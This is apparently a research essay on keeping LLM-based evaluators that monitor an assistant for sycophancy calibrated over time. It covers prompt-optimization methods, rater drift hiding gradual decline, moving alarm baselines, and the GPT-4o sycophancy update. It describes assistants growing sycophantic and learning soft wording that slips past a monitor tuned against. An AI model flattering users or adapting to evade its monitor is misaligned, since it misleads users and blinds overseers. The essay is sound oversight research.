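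These models were tiny by current standards. The assistant had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Larger reward models did better, so the remaining problem might be smaller at full scale. But the gold model applied one unchanging standard, unlike human raters, so the experiment probably overstates how well retraining would work with them.

Picking among a few sets of instructions also optimizes against the evaluator much less strongly than the thousands of training steps in Wolf's experiment, so a monitor's owners might see the same decline, but more slowly. They can avoid most of it by using one evaluator to develop the assistant and another for the monitor, and by keeping the monitor's scores out of development decisions. The two evaluators should be substantially different, because if both use the same model and similar criteria, they will probably share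 blind spots, and an assistant tuned against one will also get past the other.

### Side effects of editing criteria by hand

The owners of a fixed evaluator can repair its criteria themselves. To catch the bad emails to doctors, an editor might add a rule to flag any document the assistant bases on a false claim. Suppose the evaluator then catches 135 of the 150 bad emails each week. Suppose it also makes 190 new mistakes a week by flagging harmless conversations, such as those with school debate speeches or letters that quote a false claim to dispute it.

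Sensitivity returns to 0.90 and kappa rises from 0.46 to 0.52, so the edit may well be worth keeping. But the flagged rate rises from 8% to 11% in one week, and more than half of the additional flags are mistakes. An editor who tested the rule only on emails like the one that prompted it would have seen it catch nine in ten, but would have seen none of the 190 mistakes.

Commey's experiments show that a sensible-looking edit to a prompt can have uneven effects. They tested the instructions given to an application, not an evaluator's criteria, but in both cases someone adds text to a prompt and hopes that only the intended behaviour changes. Commey compared five versions of a prompt on three kinds of task (30 cases each): extracting data in a strict format, answering questions with citations to supplied sources, and following precise instructions.

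Adding a set of generic rules to the user's prompt raised Qwen 2.5's score on extraction from 4 out of 30 to 22, but cut its score on cited answers from 26 to 9. Llama 3's score on cited answers rose from 19 to 22, so whether the rules helped depended on the model as well as the task. Commey also tried more careful guidance that explicitly preserved each task's requirements, but scores on cited answers still fell, from 26 to 21 for Qwen 2.5 and from 19 to 16 for Llama 3.

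The drop from 26 to 9 is too large to put down to chance, but the drop from 19 to 16 could easily be noise. Commey wrote the tasks, the prompts and the checks, ran each case once, and generated many of the cases from templates. The checks for cited answers tested only for citation markers and expected terms, not for whether the sources supported the answer. The experiments are good evidence that a general improvement can badly damage performance on one task, but they give little indication of how often this happens.

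*When Rubrics Backfire* offers more direct evidence about evaluators. It reports that edits to criteria can pass a benchmark and still lower accuracy on other material. Whoever edits the criteria should therefore test each new rule on a random sample of all conversations as well as on the cases that prompted it. A new rule can also affect different models differently, so owners who replace the evaluator's model should retest rules that worked well with the old one.

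### Which failures new labels can repair

New labels are most useful for the emails to doctors, because they supply what the criteria lacked. Random sampling yields only four or five of these emails a week, so collecting 30 examples would take almost seven weeks. The owners can speed this up by searching for similar emails and having people label those too, provided they leave these extra labels out of the weekly rate. They also have to decide whether the policy covers documents that the assistant writes on a user's behalf, because more labels cannot settle that question.

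When a provider withdraws the model an evaluator runs on, new labels can help the owners fit the replacement to people's current verdicts, but they don't show how the old model would have scored this month's conversations. If the share of conversations flagged changes in the week of the switch, the owners need both models' scores on the same conversations to tell how much of the change came from the evaluator. They can only collect the old model's scores before it shuts down.

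Human labels can reveal that an assistant has adapted to its evaluator, as long as people label a random sample without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. In the example above, a weekly sample would contain ten or eleven real cases, of which the evaluator would miss about six instead of the usual one. The owners can then use those labels to update the evaluator to recognise soft wording. But if staff keep choosing instructions by the monitor's score, they will begin to select for whatever the updated evaluator misses, and the owners will have to update it again.

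A bad edit to the criteria is easier to fix, because the owners can restore the previous wording. Labels help them notice the bad edit only if the sample includes conversations that the edit wasn't meant to affect. For example, an owner who labels only emails would never see the debate speeches.

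## How automatic recalibration works and what it improves

Owners who repair an evaluator by hand have to notice the disagreements, read them, write a new rule and test it. Automatic recalibration uses software for these steps, but someone still has to configure it. Kleinkop and colleagues divide the configuration into four decisions: when to update, by which method, from which labels, and what replaces the old prompt. The prompt is everything the evaluator's model receives apart from the conversation, mainly the criteria and any worked examples. Their system, PromptOps, has a separate component for each decision, so owners can change one without changing the others.

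### When to update

The simplest policy is a fixed schedule. The default schedule in PromptOps updates the evaluator less and less often. In a stream of 500 labelled replies, it updates after replies 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. A schedule makes costs predictable, but if agreement drops sharply just after an update, the evaluator isn't corrected until the next one.

The other policy is to update when the recent error passes a limit. PromptOps can average this error over the last 20 or 50 labelled replies. After each update, it empties this window and waits for it to fill again.

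A short window reacts quickly to real changes but also to chance variation. At launch, the evaluator in the running example disagrees with people on 5.2% of conversations, so 20 labels contain about one disagreement on average. By chance alone, 28% of such windows contain two or more. If two disagreements were enough to start an update, the software would rewrite the evaluator several times a week even if it had not got worse.

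A long window is slow to detect a real change. The emails to doctors add only about four disagreements to a week's 300 labels, and ordinary variation from week to week is about as large. A trigger set high enough to avoid firing on chance variation will therefore also miss the emails for some time. Owners would do better to track sensitivity over several weeks, because the emails lower it far more than they lower agreement.

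### Which labels to learn from

An update needs some labels to learn from and others to test the result on. By default, PromptOps learns from the labels that arrived since the last update and tests new prompts on the previous batch. It can also pool all labels so far and split them into one set for learning and one for testing. Using only recent labels makes it possible to detect a change sooner, but each update is then based on fewer cases and may undo what an earlier one got right.

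Random samples test a prompt poorly when the behaviour is rare. One setting in PromptOps compares candidate prompts on 16 cases. In the running example, 16 random conversations have a 57% chance of containing no false endorsement, and a prompt that never flags anything would then get a perfect score.

Netflix avoids this by keeping its labelled set close to balanced. When its online trials began, 54% of the roughly 900 texts in the set were bad, although bad texts are far rarer in live use. Each week, the software drops some of the new labels to preserve the balance. MLflow's *Judge Alignment*, the documentation for an open-source tool that recalibrates evaluators, recommends at least 30% positive and 30% negative examples. A week's sample in the running example contains ten or eleven false endorsements, enough to make up 30% of a set of about 35 conversations. But an evaluator tuned on such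 a set may flag too readily when only one in 29 conversations is a real case, so the owners still need the random sample to measure mistaken flags.

The MLflow interface for collecting labels also shows reviewers any verdict the evaluator has already given. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, their judgments moved much closer to those suggestions, so an evaluator recalibrated on labels collected this way would partly be learning from its own verdicts.

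### Seven ways to change an evaluator

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective prompt evolution | The current prompt, some cases, and the evaluator's reasoning and errors on them | A rewritten prompt | Yes |
| Learned rules and examples | Cases on which repeated attempts got very different scores | Extra rules and worked examples | Yes |
| Rewritten criteria | The current criteria and a few labelled cases | New criteria in an otherwise unchanged prompt | Yes |
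| Example selection | A pool of labelled cases | A set of worked examples | Yes, but nothing states the rule behind them |
| Memory | People's comments on past verdicts | A growing store of principles and cases | Yes, record by record |
| Fitted mapping | Pairs of evaluator scores and human scores | A small table that converts one into the other | Yes, but it contains only numbers |
| Fine-tuning | Often thousands of labelled cases | New or changed model parameters | No |

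*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes reflective prompt evolution. The software runs the current prompt on a small batch of cases and collects the model's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, which can include people's explanations of their labels. A second language model uses this information to identify what went wrong and propose a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, the software adds it to a pool of candidates and tests it on a larger validation set.

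GEPA keeps prompts that do best on particular cases, not only the one with the best average, and can build later versions on any of them. A prompt that handles emails well can therefore survive even if it is mediocre elsewhere. When the budget runs out, the software returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set. On six tasks, including question answering and mathematics, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. None of these tasks involved keeping an evaluator in line with raters over time.

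Readable output helps owners notice when a prompt has become too specific. A prompt that GEPA produced for writing search queries gives "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as an example of a good query, and a reader can question whether such a narrow example belongs in general instructions.

SIMBA, a method in the DSPy software library, focuses on cases where an evaluator's results are inconsistent. By default, it makes six attempts at each of 32 cases and looks for the cases with the widest gap between the best and worst attempts. It then either has a model write a rule about the case or adds a successful attempt as a worked example. This suits an evaluator whose verdicts vary, but not one that makes the same mistake every time. If all six attempts approve a bad email to a doctor, there is no gap, and SIMBA will normally turn to other cases. SIMBA also chooses its final prompt using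 the same cases it learned from, which favours prompts that fit those cases too closely.

The criteria-rewriting method in PromptOps changes less. A stronger language model receives the current criteria and a limited number of labelled cases, 21 in the medium-sized version. It writes six new sets of criteria from scratch and six revisions of the current set. The software tests these twelve and the current set on the same small batch and keeps the best, which may be the current set.

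Netflix's method also uses the raters' reasons. Suppose the evaluator flags a reply because its tone is warm, while people flag it because it endorses a false claim. The labels match, so a method that compares only labels would miss the error, and the evaluator would go on flagging harmless warm replies. Kong and colleagues have a language model compare the two reasons, and they treat a mismatch as an error to correct. Trained raters checked 300 of these comparisons and agreed with the model on 98.6% of them.

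The Netflix team compared tuning with raters' reasons to tuning on labels alone, using three criteria and eight random splits of the data. On one criterion, tuning on labels alone made the evaluator worse at rejecting bad texts in every round, so the software essentially kept the original wording, while tuning with reasons improved the evaluator. On another, the original wording already performed close to the maximum, and the methods did equally well. On the third, tuning with reasons made the evaluator reject more bad texts but also more good ones. Asking raters for a sentence of explanation seems worth the extra effort, particularly when the evaluator has much room to improve.

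Example selection searches for the most helpful worked examples without changing the criteria. Jang and Silavong (2025), in *INSTAJUDGE*, tested a version at J.P. Morgan Chase that draws several sets of examples, each with the same proportions as the human labels and at least one example for each label. It then chooses the set on which the evaluator makes the most errors when given no examples. Across four business datasets, this improved the match with human labels by 56% on average over an evaluator with no examples, while tuning only the instructions improved it by 27%.

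Copying the proportions of past labels helps only while those proportions last. Examples from a period when most replies scored 3 make the evaluator more likely to give 3s. Jang and Silavong randomly split each dataset into data for selecting examples and data for testing, so both had similar proportions of labels. Their experiment therefore could not show what happens when the proportions change.

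A fitted mapping converts the evaluator's scores into the human scores that usually go with them, without changing the evaluator. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) fitted such mappings for three language models on 29 tasks, using at most 100 labelled examples per task. In one task, a nurse often labelled a reply "not medical" where the models tended to choose "non-serious". Converting the models' label into the nurse's raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from 6% to 80%.

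The average gain was 142%, but a few tasks with almost no agreement at the start account for much of it. Many other tasks improved by a few percentage points or not at all. A mapping also cannot separate two replies that received the same score, however many labels it has. If the evaluator gives a 2 to both a bad email to a doctor and a harmless letter, the mapping will treat them alike.

Fine-tuning can learn distinctions that are hard to put into words, but people can't read what it has learned. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, tested soft prompt tuning, a light form of fine-tuning. This method leaves the model unchanged and learns 32 strings of numbers to place before the written prompt. The model processes these strings like words, although they don't correspond to any actual words.

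The researchers trained on 9,615 chatbot replies, which the running example's raters would need 32 weeks to label. Agreement with people rose for all four models on all three qualities tested (bias, toxicity and personalisation), though some of the starting points were very poor. With short criteria, one model's agreement on toxicity was −0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Just giving it the human annotators' longer guidelines raised this to 0.76. Longer guidelines did not help consistently on the other two qualities, but they are worth trying before any training.

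PromptOps deploys the winning prompt immediately, while Netflix waits for a person's approval. Approval is most useful when the reviewer can read the change. With a fine-tuned evaluator, the reviewer can only compare scores from before and after the change.

### What happened when the mix of replies changed

Kleinkop and colleagues tested PromptOps on FairBotBench, a collection of 600 German and English conversations between shoppers and chatbots. Each run presented 500 chatbot replies in order, each labelled with the average of three human scores from 1 to 5. The evaluator used either GPT-5.4-nano or a compressed version of Gemma 4, and a larger model, GPT-5.4, helped write new prompts. PromptOps could learn only from earlier replies, so the results measure how well the evaluator scored replies it had not seen.

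The researchers first compared 23 configurations on streams with a steady mix of scores. Using more computing did not reliably improve results. With Gemma, the medium version of SIMBA used 18.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and reached an average error of 0.5 points. The large version used 26.3 million and did no better. Only the small and medium versions of criteria rewriting performed well for the amount of computing they used with both evaluator models.

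The researchers then built streams in which the mix of scores changed abruptly after reply 214, between the scheduled updates at 163 and 265. They used three kinds of stream, called Low-First, Split and Easy, with three samples of each. The table shows the median reduction in error for Rubric(M), the medium version of criteria rewriting, with the GPT evaluator. The reduction is measured against the unchanged original prompt, so a negative number means the updated evaluator did worse than the fixed one.

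| Stream | Before the shift (164–214) | Just after it (215–265) | After one more update (266–417) | After the last update (418–500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-First | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| Split | 55.2% | −77.7% | −106.4% | 35.8% |
| Easy | 1.3% | 27.4% | 24.4% | 30.7% |

On the Low-First streams, the updated evaluator's error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points at the shift. The fixed prompt's error fell at the same time, from roughly 0.85 to 0.6 points based on the published figures, because the new replies happened to suit its wording. The updated evaluator therefore went from 58.0% better than the fixed one to 12.1% worse, partly because it became less accurate and partly because the fixed one improved by chance.

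On the Easy streams, by contrast, updating helped very little before the shift but much more after it. The fixed prompt's error rose from about 0.5 to 0.75, while the updated evaluator's rose only from 0.47 to 0.57. Recalibration can therefore leave an evaluator better or worse prepared for a change in the cases, and owners cannot know in advance which change is coming.

The decline on the other two kinds of stream looks like specialisation to past labels. An evaluator can reduce its error by learning the most common score instead of learning to recognise the behaviour. Suppose 70% of replies deserve a 3, 15% a 2 and 15% a 4. An evaluator that gives every reply a 3 has an average error of 0.3 points. If most replies then start to deserve a 5, its error approaches 2. Kleinkop and colleagues consider specialisation consistent with their results, but their experiments do not establish that it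 caused the decline.

The choice of labels may explain why the next update, at reply 265, made performance worse on the Split streams. The software learned from replies 164 to 265, half of which came from before the shift, and tested the new criteria on replies 96 to 163, all of which came from before it. Criteria that suited the new replies could easily have scored lower on that test than criteria that suited the old ones. By the update at reply 417, half of the test replies came from after the shift, and performance recovered. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same rule applied to the Low-First streams, where the evaluator recovered somewhat relative to the fixed prompt after the update at 265.

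Other methods had smaller early gains but were more stable. On the Low-First streams with the GPT evaluator, a small version of example selection was only 10.5% better than the fixed prompt before the shift, but still 5.1% better just afterwards. GEPA followed by example selection was 50.6% better before the shift, 20.5% better just afterwards, and 27.0% better at the end. By the end of the streams, all twelve combinations of method and evaluator model were ahead of the fixed prompt, but most had not regained their earlier lead.

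Kleinkop and colleagues also tried starting updates when the error passed a limit. For Rubric(M) with the GPT evaluator on the Low-First streams, the median error over the whole stream was:

| Trigger | Window of 20 replies | Window of 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 0.4 or more | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Error of 0.6 or more | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The fixed schedule scored 0.53. The most sensitive trigger did best and limited the damage after the shift. But it also updated most often, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of good timing from that of more updates. The evaluator's error was already 0.37 before the shift, so random variation could easily push it past the limit of 0.4, and some updates were probably responses to noise. Those updates did little harm here because the labels were good.

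The quality of the labels is the main reason for caution about these results. The software immediately received a human label for every reply, whereas the running example's raters label 3% of conversations, submit their labels later, and sometimes disagree about what a false endorsement is. All 500 replies came from one benchmark, and the researchers ran each condition three times.

The experiment also changed the mix of replies but not the human scoring standard. The labels before and after reply 214 came from the same set of human scores, so following them was always correct. If raters had begun to let bad replies pass, the software would have recalibrated to their scores in the same way, and its error against those scores would have fallen just as far. PromptOps shows that an evaluator can recover its match with a stable standard after the cases change, but it provides no evidence about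 what to do when the standard changes.

### Remembering corrections and judging new cases

Rewriting a whole prompt for every new correction is slow. Databricks' *MemAlign* describes the company's faster alternative, a memory that MLflow now uses by default. A reviewer explains in ordinary language what was wrong with a verdict. The software turns the comment into a general principle, such as "evaluate safety based on intent, not just language", and saves difficult cases as examples. For each new case, the evaluator receives all the principles and the most similar saved cases (five in the company's tests).

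For the emails to doctors, a reviewer might write that helping a user act on a false claim counts as endorsing it. The evaluator would then receive that principle, and perhaps the earlier email, along with the next similar email. The owners would not need to spend weeks collecting examples. Databricks saw improvement after two to ten examples, and written comments worked slightly better than plain labels when there were five or fewer examples.

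In Databricks' own measurements, adapting the evaluator cost $0.03 and took about 40 seconds, averaged over ten datasets with up to 50 examples. GEPA, SIMBA and a similar method cost $1 to $5 and took 9 to 85 minutes. The figures for these other methods are low estimates. Databricks ran GEPA on its lightest setting, and DSPy's *Optimizers* warns that a single run can cost hundreds of dollars. Searching the evaluator's memory also adds 0.8 to 1 second to each verdict.

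The accuracy figures depend on whether the evaluator had already seen the example. On examples that reviewers had corrected, MemAlign often exceeded 90%, while the other methods tended to level off between 70% and 90%. High accuracy on corrected examples is useful if the same kinds of case recur, but it is a weak test of judgment because the memory may already contain the case and its answer. On new examples, MemAlign was better than the other methods at judging whether answers were correct, and roughly tied with them on faithfulness to sources, safety, preferences between two answers and detailed quality criteria.

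Performing about equally well at a small fraction of the cost is still a good result, if other groups can reproduce it. For a monitor, only the figures on new examples matter, because nearly every conversation it scores will be new.

A memory also changes the evaluator in small steps. Each correction can alter verdicts on similar conversations almost immediately, so one week's rate may come from dozens of slightly different evaluators. Owners can delete or overwrite a wrong record, which is easier than finding the faulty sentence in a long rewritten prompt. If they want comparable weekly rates, they could collect corrections during the week and add them all at the end.

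### What higher agreement leaves untested

Recalibration can raise an evaluator's agreement with human labels even if it stops the monitor from detecting anything. For example, if people flagged 3.5% of the cases in a held-out set, a fitted mapping that never flags anything would raise agreement on that set from 94.8% to 96.5%.

Most of the evaluator's flags are mistakes, because false endorsements are rare. A mapping like the one van den Burg and colleagues use converts each verdict into the label people most often give when the evaluator returns that verdict. For a flag, that label is "not a false endorsement", so the mapping turns every flag into a pass. The monitor then reports a false endorsement rate of zero, and its agreement with people reaches 96.5%.

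An evaluator that gives graded scores might avoid this if most conversations with the top score are real cases. But something similar may have happened in some of the published results. When the three models rated the fluency of summaries, their accuracies were 3% to 5% before the mapping and about 80% after it. The mapping could have produced such similar accuracies by predicting the most common human score every time.

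The remedy is to decide in advance what the update should improve. When Netflix's software compares criteria, it gives the share of bad texts that the evaluator rejects three times as much weight as the share of good texts that it passes. With those weights, the evaluator in the running example scores 3 × 0.90 + 0.95 = 3.65, and one that never flags anything scores 3 × 0 + 1 = 1. An automatic update that uses such a score will not replace the first evaluator with the second. Owners should still check sensitivity and specificity separately, on a random sample of conversations that the software used neither to learn nor to choose the winning criteria.

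If both measures improve on that sample, the evaluator has become better at predicting what the current raters will say about the current mix of conversations. That may be all the owners need for emails to doctors. They still do not know how the evaluator will handle the next new feature, and the Split streams show that it could do worse than the version it replaced. The improvement also does not show whether the raters' standard is still the one the owners want.

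## How recalibration can hide the change it should report

An evaluator that closely follows the current raters will also follow them when they get used to a worse assistant. Suppose the assistant in the running example becomes slightly more eager to agree each month. The raters read 300 of its conversations a week, and the new tone gradually becomes normal to them. They now give a 3 to a reply they would have scored 4 at launch. The software fits the evaluator to their labels, so the evaluator also gives the reply a 3. Because the monitor flags only scores of 4 or more, it stops counting the reply, even though the reply is as bad as before.

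The argument has four premises:

1. The assistant's behaviour changes.
2. People judge the new behaviour more leniently because they have been reading it.
3. Software updates the evaluator to match their verdicts.
4. The owners check the evaluator by its agreement with the same people.

If all four hold, the monitor reports less change than took place, and agreement stays high throughout. The claim about leniency is the most doubtful, though some evidence supports it. Participants in the dot experiment called fewer ambiguous dots blue when blue dots became common, and some EvalGen users relaxed their proper-noun rule after reading the model's outputs. But neither study followed raters through months of work.

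tianpan.co's *The Eval Rubric Pulled By Two Drift Vectors*, an essay that argues the point without data of its own, calls this the recalibration trap. Once the owners have tuned the evaluator to the current raters, neither can serve as a fixed point for detecting movement in the other. The essay does not oppose recalibration. It objects to adjusting both sides at once and then treating their agreement as a measure of the system's quality.

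### A simple model of absorption

A small model shows how large the effect could be. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let b(t) be the average severity of the behaviour in week t, judged by the launch standard and counted in points above the launch level. It rises by δ each week. Let s(t) be the level that raters have come to treat as normal, also counted from launch. Each week it closes a fraction β of its distance from the current behaviour:

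b(t+1) = b(t) + δ

s(t+1) = s(t) + β(b(t) − s(t))

Raters score replies relative to what seems normal, and the recalibrated evaluator copies them exactly. The monitor therefore reports the gap d(t) = b(t) − s(t). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

d(t+1) = δ + (1 − β)d(t)

Each week, the gap grows by δ because the behaviour worsens and shrinks by βd(t) because people adapt. The two effects cancel when d = δ/β, so the reported gap levels off at that value, however long the decline continues.

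With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the reported gap levels off near 0.5, while severity by the launch standard rises by 2.6 over 52 weeks. If average severity was 1.5 at launch, the launch raters would then give the assistant's replies an average of 4.1, but the monitor would report 2.0. An alarm set at 1.0 above the launch level would never sound, because the reported gap stays near 0.5.

A sudden change is easier to detect, but only for a while. If severity jumps by 2 points and stays there, the reported gap starts at 2 and shrinks by 10% each week. The gap stays above 1.0 for less than seven weeks, so owners who review the monitor once a quarter could miss the change.

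| Fraction of the gap that people close each week (β) | Reported rise after 52 weeks of slow decline | Week in which an alarm at 1.0 sounds | Time that a sudden 2-point jump stays above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 20 | Indefinitely |
| 0.02 | 1.6 | 26 | Under 35 weeks |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | Never | Under 14 weeks |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Never | Under 7 weeks |

When β is zero, the software still refits the evaluator to new labels every week, but the monitor shows the whole change because the raters still apply the standard they used at launch. Refitting therefore hides change only when the labels depend on the system.

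Owners could make the alarm more sensitive by setting it at 0.4. It would then sound in week 16, when the true rise is 0.8. But it would also go off more often by chance, and it would still miss any decline slower than 0.04 points a week.

Keeping the evaluator fixed would preserve the full reading of 2.6, but its scores would drift away from the raters'. Software that monitors agreement would flag this as a fault in the evaluator. Kleinkop and colleagues tried starting an update when the average error reached 0.4. In the model, a fixed evaluator's error passes that limit in week 17, three weeks before its reading would set off the alarm at 1.0. The update then cuts the reported rise from 0.85 to about 0.42. It also removes the growing disagreement, which was evidence that the raters had changed.

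The model is probably exaggerated in some ways. In it, people adapt to everything at the same rate, whereas real raters might get used to a gushing tone within weeks and never get used to dangerous medical advice. Written criteria should also slow their adaptation. If raters adapt only to tone, the monitor will still report the full increase in plainly false statements.

### Alarm baselines that follow the data

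Owners can lose the same information even with a fixed evaluator and perfectly steady raters. Many alarms compare this week's rate with a baseline that the software updates from recent weeks. If the baseline moves a fraction β of the way toward the current rate each week, the gap between them follows the same equation as before, with the baseline in place of the raters' sense of what is normal.

A rolling average works in much the same way. Suppose the flagged rate in the running example climbs from 8% by a tenth of a percentage point a week, reaching 13.2% after a year. Three baselines give very different results:

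| Baseline | Reported rise after 52 weeks | Week in which an alarm at one percentage point sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Launch rate | 5.2 points | 10 |
| Average of all earlier weeks | About 2.7 points | 19 |
| Average of the previous eight weeks | 0.45 points | Never |

The eight-week average is always about four and a half weeks out of date, so the monitor reports only about four and a half weeks' worth of change. The average of all earlier weeks falls further behind each week, so using it halves the reported rise but doesn't cap it.

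A moving baseline helps when the first measurements are too few to establish what is normal. Factories have long had this problem with control charts, which track a measurement over time and give an alarm when it leaves set limits. In 1987, D. M. Hawkins proposed a "self-starting" chart that estimates the normal level from the same data it monitors. Such charts are attractive because they can detect a change in real time without a separate calibration phase (Bourazas, 2024, *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*).

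Recalibration has a drawback, because data from after a change also enter the estimate of normal. Bourazas (2026) gives an example in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, with ten observations from a process that averages 0, followed by twenty from one that averages 1. The self-starting chart detects the shift, but Bourazas warns that its signal may weaken as the estimates absorb the later observations. By the end, two thirds of the data used to estimate the average come from after the shift.

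*The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019) measured this loss by simulating 100,000 charts for each of several scenarios. Each chart monitored samples of five measurements. Whenever a sample did not set off an alarm, the software added it to the baseline and recalculated the limits. In one scenario, the process occasionally shifted by half a standard deviation and stayed there until the chart gave an alarm.

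The simplest kind of chart tests each sample separately. It gave an alarm on 1.07% of shifted samples when nobody could trace the start of the shift, and on 2.25% when an operator could trace it and remove the affected samples from the baseline. Leaving affected samples in the baseline also raised the false alarm rate from 0.27% to 0.86% of normal samples, because the baseline no longer represented normal samples accurately.

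The loss was much smaller for CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations over time. They gave alarms on 11.1% of the shifted samples without tracing and 12.6% with it. For shifts of two standard deviations, the simple chart caught about 93% of shifted samples either way, since it rejected most of them before they could enter the baseline. The loss is greatest when the change is small and lasting and the alarm checks each period separately. A slow increase in sycophancy on a dashboard with a weekly margin fits that description well.

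Updating helped when the new data were clean. After only five initial samples, the middle 80% of the simple charts had false-alarm rates from 0.05% to 3%. Updating on normal data narrowed this range to between 0.24% and 0.30%. Huberts and colleagues recommend updating the limits if the operator can find the cause of each alarm and trace when it began. Owners of a monitor can often do that after a new release because it has a date, but a gradual change in behaviour has no obvious starting point.

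The running example hardly needs a moving baseline. With 10,000 conversations, chance alone shifts the weekly flagged rate by about 0.3 percentage points, so one launch week is a good enough reference. The human rate, based on 300 labels a week, varies more, by about 1.1 points. Averaging the first eight weeks would reduce that variation to about 0.4 points, and the owners could then freeze that average as the baseline.

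### Labelling only what the evaluator flags

False endorsements are rare, so most labels from a random sample go to ordinary replies. Owners may prefer to have people label only the flagged conversations, about two in five of which are real cases. This saves a lot of effort, but the software then receives corrections only for wrong flags, because people never see the cases the evaluator missed.

An evaluator that learns from these labels can reduce its measured error only by flagging less. Suppose the assistant's behaviour stays the same, and each update removes half of the mistaken flags along with a tenth of the correct ones that look similar.

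| Updates | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that people confirm | Flagged rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 315 | 482 | 40% | 8.0% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 284 | 241 | 54% | 5.2% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 255 | 121 | 68% | 3.8% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 230 | 60 | 79% | 2.9% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 207 | 30 | 87% | 2.4% | 0.59 |

The owners see people confirm a growing share of the flags. A check of every conversation would also have shown agreement rising from 94.8% to 98.3% and kappa from 0.53 to 0.70, because mistaken flags were the most common error at the start. This evaluator would be an improvement for some purposes, but it is misleading as a monitor because the flagged rate has fallen by more than two thirds while the assistant's behaviour has stayed the same. Even if the true rate had doubled over the same period, the flagged rate would have fallen to about 4.4%.

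New kinds of bad reply are a bigger problem. If the assistant starts to endorse false claims in soft wording, the evaluator passes those replies and nobody labels them, so later updates can't correct for them. Huberts's simulated charts had a similar weakness, because they treated a shifted sample that set off no alarm as normal and added it to the baseline.

The obvious remedy is to label some conversations that the evaluator passed. Kong and colleagues do this at Netflix by drawing the weekly sample from texts the evaluator accepted at once, texts it accepted after revision, and texts it rejected. In the running example, the evaluator misses 35 cases among about 9,200 passes, so 300 random passes would contain only about one, too few to learn from. But if 300 soft endorsements a week also slipped through, the same sample would contain about eleven misses, so even a modest random sample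 can reveal a large change. To study ordinary misses, owners could also label conversations that scored 3, just below the threshold, and keep them out of the weekly rate.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

The cheapest labels come from users, who can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. PromptOps can accept these ratings as feedback but was not tested with them. In a sycophancy monitor, the behaviour being monitored would influence these labels from the first day, even if nobody's standards changed, because a sycophantic reply pleases the person who rates it.

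OpenAI says that its GPT-4o update of April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training pushes a model to raise. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made the problem worse, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed memory and the freshness of the data. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of training, so it is unclear how much difference the new signal made.

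These ratings were a training signal, and nobody recalibrated an evaluator on them, so the case is not an example of absorption. It is still useful evidence about the labels, because two groups reacted differently to the same model. Unlike the users in the small trial, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and later called this the wrong decision. An evaluator recalibrated on the users' ratings would have moved away from the testers' judgment, which was closer to the company's written policy against sycophancy.

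User feedback was still of some use. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release, and by then it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Avoiding such data entirely may be too strict for training, but it is sensible when labelling sycophancy. Owners can use a thumbs-down to find conversations that raters should read, without treating a thumbs-up as proof that a reply was fine.

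### Independent raters and better standards

Defenders of recalibration can reply that owners don't have to use labels that depend on the system. They can hire raters who do not use the assistant, train them on the launch criteria and replace them before they get used to its replies. In the model with β = 0.1, raters who start in week 52 would initially report a rise of 2.6. In their fourth week they would still report about 2.0, while a permanent team would report 0.5. An evaluator recalibrated on these new raters' labels would have set off the alarm months earlier.

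This is a strong reply, but rotation has drawbacks. New raters make more mistakes, and the reported rate may jump whenever the team changes. The owners could measure that jump by having the old and new groups overlap for a week and label the same conversations. Rotation also cannot help much if people everywhere have got used to flattering assistants, because the replacements will already judge by the new standard.

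Labelling a random sample of conversations, rather than only flagged ones, reveals cases the monitor missed. But it doesn't correct for a rater whose standard has slipped, because the rater will apply the same standard to random and flagged conversations.

A more fundamental reply is that the launch standard may have been wrong. Suppose the launch raters counted sympathy as flattery and gave a 3 to any response that opened with "that sounds frustrating". Later raters realise that the assistant can acknowledge a feeling without endorsing a false claim, and they give these responses a 1. If the assistant has meanwhile become more sympathetic, much of the rise in scores under the launch standard comes from that mistake, and the recalibrated evaluator's smaller figure is closer to the truth.

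A later standard can also be stricter. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier, and that it needed to treat this use with great care. It also listed fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the update's faults. A monitor whose criteria cover only false factual claims would miss a reply that encourages an impulsive resignation. Recalibrating it to the later standard would make it report more of the harm.

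In both examples the raters could defend the change, so the owners should recalculate the launch rate under the new standard. An automatic update adopts the new standard without requiring a reason and leaves the launch rate unchanged, so even a justified change can produce a misleading trend.

### When raters and evaluator learn from each other

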